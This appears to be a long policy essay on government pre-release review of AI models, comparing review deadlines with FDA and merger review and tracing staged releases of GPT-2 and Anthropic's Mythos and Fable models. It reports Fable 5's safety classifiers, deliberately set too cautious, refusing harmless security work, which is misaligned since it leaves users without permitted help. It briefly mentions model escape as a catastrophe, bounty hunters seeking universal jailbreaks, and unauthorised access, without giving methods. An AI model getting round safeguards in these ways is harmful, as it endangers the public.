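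The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Such incidents include an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped someone develop, and a model escaping its developer's control.

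Here the deadline limits the restriction. A provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90, and the secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. If a final order followed a provisional one without a gap, the government could keep a model off the market for

45 + 90 = 135 days

before it had to make its case again. If officials did nothing, the company could release the model. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

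This protects against official neglect better than a deadline on testing does, because a restriction can't continue by default. It also avoids holding back every model to catch a few. But the bill has no review window. A company could publish its report and launch on the same day, so officials might have no test results to base a finding on. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", backed by strong enforcement powers.

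Officials would have some other sources of evidence. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verification organisation with continuing access to their records. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. A smaller company could build a dangerous model without having to retain such an organisation.

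The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of the June shutdown on those grounds, but the government might still use export controls and give a different reason.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would allow the government to block certain models it judged unsafe. It would also require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and allow them to challenge a block in federal court. The senators hadn't published a text or agreed how much power the government should have. If a company couldn't sell its model while the court considered the case, a slow court would keep the model off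 the market just as a slow review would.

### De Mooy's list of outcomes

In August, before the Senate talks became public, De Mooy proposed a standard for judging the White House's secret framework. Under it, a review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model. To restrict the model for longer, the government would have to name a legal power that allowed this and explain why it was using it.

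Every review would end in one of five decisions:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

Officials would have to give written reasons based on published standards. The developer could appeal to a different government authority and would see the evidence against its model, except for details that officials had to withhold for national security.

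A closed list prevents informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 in June. It also lets officials match their response to what they know. If the only problem with a model is that it helps with hacking, they could approve limited deployment to security firms, which would be less disruptive than a complete hold.

The fixed delay is the option most open to abuse. If officials could choose it whenever they were busy, the maximum length would mean little. In the capacity example, officials could honestly say that no team was free for the two leftover models, but that reason has nothing to do with the models themselves. If the published standards didn't allow delays for that reason, both models would go on sale after a single day of testing.

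Congress could allow one short extension for a model that CAISI had barely begun to examine. In the example, an extension of ten working days would give the testers 11 days with each model, about as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1. The company could then launch unless the testers had found something that justified a restriction. This would limit what companies lose through understaffing and prevent the release of a model that nobody had examined. But officials might come to treat the extra ten days as part of the normal window.

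De Mooy proposes that the government publish a log of extensions and waivers so that Congress could see if this was happening. If officials repeatedly failed to report on their reviews, the scheme would end unless Congress renewed it. That would be a strong penalty for an agency that values its power, but it could reward an administration that wants to end the reviews.

### How companies could use the clock

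Whatever the default, both sides will argue about when the review window starts. Suppose Northlight gives CAISI an ordinary version of Heron on day 1 but doesn't supply the version without safeguards until day 11. A 21-day window that started at the first login would give the testers only 11 days with the version they need to measure Heron's abilities, while one that started once they had everything would give them all 21.

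Release by default makes the first of these rules dangerous. A developer can shorten the review by sending documents late or answering questions slowly, and still launch on time. OpenAI's phrase "other constraints" might cover delays the developer caused, although the blueprint's examples all concern CAISI's own resources. Developers would also gain by submitting a model when they knew the testers were busy, because a model CAISI had no time to examine would launch sooner than one it did examine.

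Under a hold-by-default rule, developers have more reason to cooperate, because each late document delays their own launch. But the rule also makes an early place in the queue valuable, so a company might submit a half-finished model to secure a place and replace the model later. Testers would then spend days on a version no customer will use.

A law could start the review clock only when the submission is complete, but someone would have to decide what "complete" means. If CAISI could keep asking for more documents, it could hold a model indefinitely, even under a law that promised release by default. Congress could publish a list of what a developer must supply and give CAISI, say, two working days to identify anything missing. If CAISI raised no objection in that time, the clock would start.

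Pauses create a similar problem. It seems fair to stop the clock while testers wait for a developer's answer, since otherwise the developer gains by being slow. But a reviewer running out of time could send a trivial question on day 20 to get a pause. The law could allow pauses only for questions that hold up a particular test, end each pause when the developer answers, and cap the total paused time in a review. CAISI shouldn't be able to pause the clock because its own staff are busy, since understaffing would then restore the veto.

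A sensible rule for changes made during a review would let the developer fix safeguards without restarting the review window, give testers a few more days to check the fix, and require a new review if the model became substantially more capable. If every change restarted the full window, a developer that found a flaw on day 15 would have a reason to leave it unfixed until after the launch. But a developer that never faced a restart could submit a cautious version and replace it with a more capable one on day 21.

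### How reviewers and legislators would respond

The default also affects how carefully officials work. Under hold by default, a tester who clears a model that later causes a disaster may lose their career, but people rarely blame a tester for delaying a model's benefits by three weeks. A cautious official will therefore tend to keep testing after the extra days are no longer worthwhile.

Release by default, by contrast, gives testers a reason to start with the worst dangers and prepare their experiments in advance, since anything they find after the deadline may come too late. They may also call a thin review complete to avoid the embarrassment of missing the date. In the capacity example, CAISI could give each model 12.6 team-days and report five evaluations on time. Its record would look better than if it had examined three models properly and admitted that it never reached the other two.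 Publishing which tests the reviewers ran would make thin reviews harder to hide.

If officials could also block a release, a tight deadline might make them do so too readily. A reviewer who found something worrying on day 19 and had no time to check it would have to choose between allowing the release and restricting the model on weak evidence. Drug and merger regulators, who have worked under deadlines for decades, face the same choice. A short extension to check that result would usually be better than either option.

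Under release by default, legislators have less reason to fund the reviewer. If Congress cuts CAISI's budget, models still go on sale, and the public may not notice that testers are examining fewer of them. Companies that dislike the reviews could lobby for the cut. Under hold by default, the same companies would lose money with every week of delay and would press Congress to fund more testers. They might also press Congress to abolish the reviews, especially if a foreign rival were catching up.

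OpenAI's plan to make evaluations compulsory only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity" adds to the problem. If nobody has the job of deciding when CAISI is ready, Congress could postpone the requirement indefinitely by keeping the center small. Khan points to another danger. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, and if that part took effect before CAISI was ready, companies would face neither state rules nor a working federal review. Congress could avoid this by leaving the state laws in force until CAISI had met its deadlines for, say, a year.

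## What deadlines have done in drug and merger review

US officials and AI executives have pointed to drug and aviation approval as models for reviewing AI. Drug approval is especially useful for judging deadlines, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to target dates since the 1990s and researchers have tracked what happened to the drugs it approved. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target date, whereas two companies under merger review may merge once their waiting period ends.

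### How the drug clock works

Under a 1938 American law, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide and thought the safety evidence was weak. She kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, and the 60 days started again each time it resubmitted. The application was still pending in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

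Companies and patients then complained about delay, and AIDS activists pressed for faster access. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* reports that the FDA's review of a typical new drug took 2.6 years by the late 1980s. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA accepted target dates in return. It had to complete 90% of priority reviews, for drugs likely to be a significant advance, within six months. The target for standard reviews was 12 months and later became ten. Since late 2012, the review period for most entirely new drugs has started after a 60-day check of the application, so the target dates fall about eight months after submission for priority reviews and 12 months for standard ones.

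A drug isn't approved automatically when the FDA misses its review deadline. The agency promises only to "review and act on" an application, which Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, compare to refereeing at an academic journal. It can meet its target by sending the company a list of deficiencies, which the company must fix before applying again. After more than a decade of meeting nearly all its deadlines, the FDA began missing them often again, according to Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*, and those drugs had to wait.

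The deadline still puts pressure on the FDA, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and an agency that often missed its targets could lose money it needs for staff. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's proposal for AI uses this option, in which a late reviewer risks losing funding but the product stays on hold.

Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) attributes about two-thirds of the drop to the new user-fee system. Deadlines were not the only cause, since the fees also paid for more reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and a colleague (2003) studied 843 applications and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff.

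### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a target date with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted how many the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons or gave a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The drugs approved just before the target date had a 14% chance of such a problem, compared with 3% for the others.

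The FDA disputed Carpenter's data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the agency itself had missed "a whole bunch". The corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

The FDA published its own count for the same numbers of drugs. It had withdrawn 5.7% of the near-deadline drugs and 2.7% of the others, and had added boxed warnings to 11.4% and 8.4%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. The FDA listed withdrawals and boxed warnings separately but named the drugs, so the lists can be combined. Counting each drug once gives 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 23 of the 226 others with at least one of the two problems.

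| Withdrawn or given a new boxed warning | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's original figures | 14% | 3% |
| Carpenter's corrected figures | 15% | 5% |
| The FDA's lists combined | 15% | 10% |

The two sides therefore agreed about the drugs approved near the deadline and disagreed about the comparison group. They may have disagreed partly about which warnings to count. Seven of the FDA's 23 drugs are antidepressants or antipsychotics, such as Celexa and Zyprexa, that got warnings applied to a whole class of drugs. Such warnings are weak evidence of whether the FDA rushed one drug's review. But some near-deadline drugs got class warnings too, so excluding all class warnings would lower both figures.

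There were also very few withdrawals. Five of the near-deadline drugs were withdrawn, including the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved after 5.9 months against a target of six. If the FDA had approved any two of the five a few months later, the withdrawal rate would have been 3.5% in both groups.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month target existed, a priority drug that was still waiting was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. The approval rate in month six was also nearly 12 times the rate in month eight, after the deadline had passed. Before 1992, there was no peak in month six.

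They then compared safety problems among 337 newer drugs, taking account of the disease each drug treated, its priority status and how many similar drugs existed. For near-deadline approvals, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of ordinary drugs got a warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean about 15% for near-deadline drugs:

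(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 3.27 ≈ 0.172, and 0.172 ÷ 1.172 ≈ 0.15.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens late in the review, when reviewers may already have decided to approve the drug but have too little time to work out its label and tell doctors about the risks.

*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replied that this dataset also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. After correcting for both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already disputed the 2008 study, so both sides had a position to defend. The bunching of approvals is well supported, but whether it causes harm is much less certain.

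Some of the rush would probably happen without official deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of them, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Cohen and colleagues know of no country that formally judges its drug regulator on year-end output, and think officials want to finish pending work before the new year. The December surge was larger in years when the regulator had approved few drugs before December.

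Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths than similar drugs approved at other times. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year from rushed review. They couldn't measure how many patients the same drugs helped, so they don't know whether the rush did more harm than good. One remedy they propose is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in a busy period get a second review before the final go-ahead.

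### What patients gained from speed

Studies that compare the years before and after 1992 are more favourable to the deadlines. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found no statistically significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, which was about 2–3% in both periods. But Philipson and colleagues, whose team included the same researchers, acknowledged that the comparison could easily miss a real change because withdrawals are so rare.

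These results are compatible with Carpenter's. The fees gave the FDA more reviewers, which may have improved the average review, while the deadlines may have made the last few weeks of some reviews worse. Comparing two eras would mix these effects.

Grabowski and Wang studied drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and found no link between reports of serious side effects and the length of the FDA's review, after controlling for other factors. Novel drugs had more reported problems. So did drugs that reached the United States with little or no delay after their launch elsewhere, because American officials had less foreign experience to learn from. Clinical trials usually enrol a few thousand people and would not normally detect a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, so reviewers can't find such a problem by spending longer on the same trial results.

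Some drug safety problems take decades to appear. Drugs approved since 1992 have a one in three chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn for safety reasons within 25 years, according to research in *Health Affairs* reported by PharmaTimes. The FDA's count in the 2008 dispute stopped at the end of 2007, only two years after the last approvals it covered.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) make the strongest claim for speed in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

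Nobody counted those saved years directly. Philipson and colleagues estimated how much later each drug would have arrived without the 1992 law, then used sales figures to value the earlier access at $14 billion to $31 billion for manufacturers and patients together. The lower figure of 140,000 is what results from valuing a year of life at $100,000:

$14 billion ÷ $100,000 = 140,000.

Their 2005 working paper also considered a value of $300,000, which reduces the gain to between about 47,000 and 103,000 years. The lower end of that range is smaller than the maximum loss.

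They calculated the loss harshly in one respect, by assuming that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody and that a slower FDA would never have approved them. But they counted only deaths that somebody had reported to the FDA, and reporting is largely voluntary. In *The Lancet* in 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx alone had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Suppose that a quarter of the lower number died and each lost ten years of life:

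88,000 × 0.25 × 10 = 220,000 years.

On those invented but fairly cautious assumptions, Vioxx alone did about four times as much harm as the supposed maximum for all the drugs together. The FDA might well have approved it even without a deadline, so this doesn't prove that speed was to blame. It does mean that one bad approval can outweigh the gains from many good ones, so a low average withdrawal rate is weak evidence that a review system is safe.

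### How the merger clock works

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They must then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. If they combine their businesses during that time, they can face fines for each day of the violation.

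One of the two agencies examines the deal. If it sees no problem, it can grant early termination of the waiting period, and the companies may close at once. The agencies suspended this practice in February 2021 and resumed it in 2025. If the agency does nothing, the period expires and the companies may also close. This default release isn't approval, because the government can still sue later.

If the agency is worried, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data before the 30 days run out. Collecting the material often takes months, and the companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. In a cash tender offer, the wait ends ten days after the buyer has substantially complied. The companies may then close the deal unless a court stops them, so an agency that wants to block it has to go to a judge with evidence.

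In recent years the agencies have issued second requests for only about 2% of reported mergers. The first 30 days therefore work as a quick screen that lets most companies go ahead and leaves officials more time for difficult deals. The June 2026 order's window of up to 30 days for reviewing AI models resembles this first stage, but the order has no equivalent of a second request.

### How 30 days can become nine months

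Companies often give the agencies extra time voluntarily. In a "pull and refile", the buyer withdraws its notification just before the first period ends and submits it again within two business days. It can do this once without paying another fee, and the agency gets a new 30 days. The whole first stage can then last about

30 + 2 + 30 = 62 days.

The buyer does this to avoid a possible second request, which would take much longer. If officials have one remaining question on day 28, another month may be enough to answer it.

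In a timing agreement, companies that have received a second request promise not to close for a certain time after they comply, often 60 to 90 days. They may get a narrower request for documents in return, or a better chance to settle the case. Suppose the agency issues its request on day 30, the companies take 150 days to comply, and they agree to wait 90 days after that. The earliest closing date is day

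30 + 150 + 90 = 270.

The law guarantees the agency only 30 days after the companies comply, so the agreement adds 60. The companies can refuse the extra time, but an agency that feels rushed may sue on the evidence it has. The formal deadline matters mostly as a starting point for bargaining, and each side can make the other's position worse.

AI developers would probably bargain in the same way. A company could offer CAISI ten more days to avoid an unfavourable report, even under a law with release by default. Merging companies find such offers worthwhile because the government can sue. A reviewer that could only give advice, like CAISI under OpenAI's proposal, would have less to bargain with. Private extensions would also make the official time limit a poor guide to how long reviews took, unless the government published the actual dates.

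### Paying for the reviewers

Fees are the easiest part of the drug system to copy. A company paid $100,000 in 1993 to submit a new drug with clinical data, and now pays more than $4 million. In the earlier example of five AI companies submitting four models each per year, CAISI could raise the $100 million a year proposed in the House draft by charging

$100 million ÷ 20 = $5 million per model.

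This would be a small cost for a company that spends billions on computing, and CAISI could hire testers before the models arrived. But the funding would come from only five companies. If one stopped releasing models, a fifth of the money would disappear, and all five would have a strong interest in how CAISI spent the rest.

People disagree about how fees have affected the FDA. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told POGO, a government watchdog, that they had made the agency more protective of industry. David Kessler, the former FDA commissioner who helped establish the fees, thought the agency was stronger on balance but warned that they could introduce "subtle biases". For AI, Congress could reduce the risk of bias by setting the fee in law and sending the money to CAISI regardless of what it finds or how fast it works. But CAISI would then lack the threat to funding that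 makes the FDA take its deadlines seriously.

### Reading evidence and producing it

Drug companies spend years on clinical trials before submitting the results to the FDA, which uses its six or ten months mainly to check and interpret them. Merger officials also work largely from companies' documents and data. AI testers, however, have to run many of their experiments during the review window. A short deadline can therefore reduce the evidence they gather as well as the time they have to interpret it, so 30 days is tighter for an AI model than the comparison with mergers suggests.

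A drug also stays the same after approval. Its manufacturer needs further permission for important changes, and doctors can gather evidence about the same molecule for decades. An AI company may replace its model within months, before anyone has learned much about the old version. Annual or even monthly updates would leave reviewers with a much less useful record than the one researchers used to study Vioxx. But a company can correct a fault in a model on its own servers far faster than a manufacturer can reformulate a drug.

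The small number of AI developers makes it harder to find out whether a deadline causes harm. Suppose that serious problems appeared after 5% of unhurried AI reviews and 15% of hurried ones, as in Carpenter's corrected drug figures. By a standard statistical rule, researchers would need about 140 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 models a year, split equally, that would take

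280 ÷ 20 = 14 years.

Researchers had data on 314 drugs and still couldn't settle the argument over deadlines. AI reviewers would do better to record what they had to leave out of each review and retest some models after launch, as in the holding tank that Cohen and colleagues propose for drugs. They could retest the models they examined during busy weeks, when they were most likely to miss a problem.

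### Undoing a mistake

Regulators can withdraw a drug, though they can't undo the harm to people who took it. Mergers are harder to reverse, because the companies combine their staff, customers and technology. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, then sued in 2020 to break up the company, now called Meta. A federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC could still sue after the review deadline, but that was a weak substitute for blocking the deal in time, if the agency should have blocked it at all.

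A hosted AI model is more like a drug than a merger because it is easier to withdraw, while published weights are harder to take back than either. A rare side effect stays rare when more people take a drug, but once one attacker finds a way round a model's safeguards, others can copy it. A flaw that testers had almost no chance of finding in 30 days could therefore be widely exploited soon after release.

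The harm from waiting also varies. A patient with no other treatment may die during a month's delay, whereas most AI customers can keep using the previous model. Some customers are closer to the patient's position, such as a hospital that needs a new model to find security flaws in its network before attackers do.

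## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a chosen group, such as a hospital's security team, before the public. The developer limits what the group can do with the model, for instance by allowing only defensive work or recording every request. It then watches for signals it chose beforehand and uses them to decide whether to widen access, keep it at the same level or withdraw the model.

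Suppose Northlight gives Heron to 50 security firms for six weeks. It decides in advance to admit 200 more if software makers fix flaws about as fast as Heron finds them, to admit no more for now if repairs fall behind, and to withdraw Heron if an outsider gets into one of the firms' accounts. Without rules like these, Northlight could treat almost any result as a reason to admit more firms.

Partners can learn things that a laboratory can't, such as whether a reported flaw matters in their own software and how long it takes to fix. The public then tries requests that no tester thought of. Meanwhile, people outside the first group have to use an older model, and some of them face the same attackers as the partners.

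### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

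*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, presents staged release as the plan from the start. MIT Technology Review described staging as a change of position in May, after OpenAI had first withheld the full model. Some researchers thought the caution was sensible and others called it a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released a different size of GPT-2 to everyone at each stage, so public use of the smallest version couldn't show what the largest would do. OpenAI therefore gave the full model privately to four research organisations. Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the model's writing.

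The Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But the Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

Detection also fell short. In August OpenAI had said that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but its own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that 100 of 10,000 posts came from GPT-2. It would flag 95 of those and 495 human posts, so the share of flagged posts that really came from the model would be

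95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged it couldn't know about every threat. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model five times as large, so holding back the last version would have achieved little. OpenAI also wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

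The decision was reasonable, but it is unclear what finding would have changed it. OpenAI had warned that a partner's results or malicious use might alter the plan, but did not say how bad either would have to be.

### Mythos Preview and its first partners

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages, giving access to successively larger groups. The model ran on Anthropic's own servers, so the company could later cut off any group. On 7 April it named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

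Anthropic didn't plan to make this version of Claude Mythos generally available. It first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, and it planned to refine them on a less dangerous Opus model. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. These counts don't separate the model's skill from the extra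 money and effort put into the search, which was also Epoch AI's main doubt.

Anthropic published more detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. People, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. If the rest are similar, the scan has found

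6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,900

serious flaws. The true number could be lower if the checkers started with the most convincing reports.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws of every severity had been patched, or 6%. Some patches were probably still on the way, because the usual disclosure policy allows 90 days and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

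Tests before April could have shown that Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws, but not how quickly hundreds of separate projects could repair them. A longer stage protects people only if maintainers use the extra weeks to write patches and users install the patches. The general release of a model of the same class came only 63 days after the April announcement, so even a flaw reported on the first day could still have been within its 90-day disclosure period.

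### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also getting access. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. This was a reason to widen access quickly, since defenders who joined in December might have no head start.

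In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" the robust safeguards that general access would need. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The engineers may have finished their work that week, or the post may have been out of date. Anthropic hadn't published a standard that the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders couldn't check.

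Claude Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards, went to existing Mythos Preview users. On Fable 5, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests instead, and the user got a notice of the switch.

Outsiders seeking a reward had spent over 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly any request. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

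Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too cautious so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Product manager Dianne Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company would improve them after launch. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average doesn't show which users were affected most. If people working in security or biology accounted for 4% of sessions, and the classifiers interrupted all of those sessions and no others, the average would be only 4%.

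Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In August the company narrowed the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

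That was a clear gain from real use, but it involved mistakes that are easier to notice, because customers complain when a homework question is blocked. A criminal who gets a dangerous answer doesn't report it, so Anthropic keeps records of requests to these models for 30 days by default to look for such cases.

Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* that Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September. In November, Anthropic again released one model in two versions: Fable 5.2 for everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, for organisations that apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes to Fable's safeguards. Most customers therefore lose very little performance, although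 the loss is much larger in the fields that the safeguards cover.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Existing Mythos Preview users |
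| 12 June | Both | Nobody, after the government's directive |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 American organisations on a government-approved list |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Everyone, with an extra safeguard |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who passed one of three levels of checks |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone, with safeguards |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Applicants in cybersecurity and biomedical research who passed checks |

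### Who gets to be a trusted partner

At first Anthropic chose the partners. Organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), while OpenAI vetted security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Federal agencies also had to ask for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes the White House discussing terms with Anthropic in April, during the company's feud with the Pentagon.

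By late June the government was deciding who could return. According to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, the approved list included more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500. Many on the list already belonged to Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had announced places for about 200 organisations by then, so a large share of members probably had to keep waiting.

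All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis. Excluding allies also has a practical drawback, because American companies use software that people maintain abroad.

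The government published no criteria for its list. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that "no one knows how these companies are picked". De Mooy, who in August put the number with access at roughly 100, called the selection an industrial policy without accountability. De Mooy also warned that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups would never have the standing to negotiate a place on the list.

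Choosing which companies get early access can help incumbents. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products, were among the launch partners. They could use Mythos Preview to fix their own products and learn to work with such a model months before smaller competitors. Customers might then choose the bigger companies because their software really was safer, which would make the advantage hard to reverse.

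The security case for starting with large organisations is also strong, because a flaw in an operating system affects far more people than one in a start-up's app. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect over 100 million people. Each new partner also gives thieves another way to reach the model. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group reportedly accessing Anthropic's "most dangerous AI", presumably Mythos Preview, days after launch.

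*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI, sets out three approaches, from promoting access to denying it by default. It recommends that defenders generally meet a higher standard of security maturity to use a more capable model. This requirement would favour established organisations even without lobbying. The paper also suggests technical controls that could let developers give access to less mature defenders.

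Anthropic tried something similar in August, when it put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, qualified people still had to approve any change. Such a narrow product can reach more customers than the unrestricted model because it gives them fewer opportunities for misuse.

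The security argument justifies admitting some organisations before others, but not hiding how the others could qualify. Anthropic has since answered much of this complaint. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, describes three levels of access and the evidence each requires:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating attacks and analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with proof of identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
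- **Red Team Access** lets organisations simulate attacks with permission. They need evidence such as professional certifications, and the target is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower.
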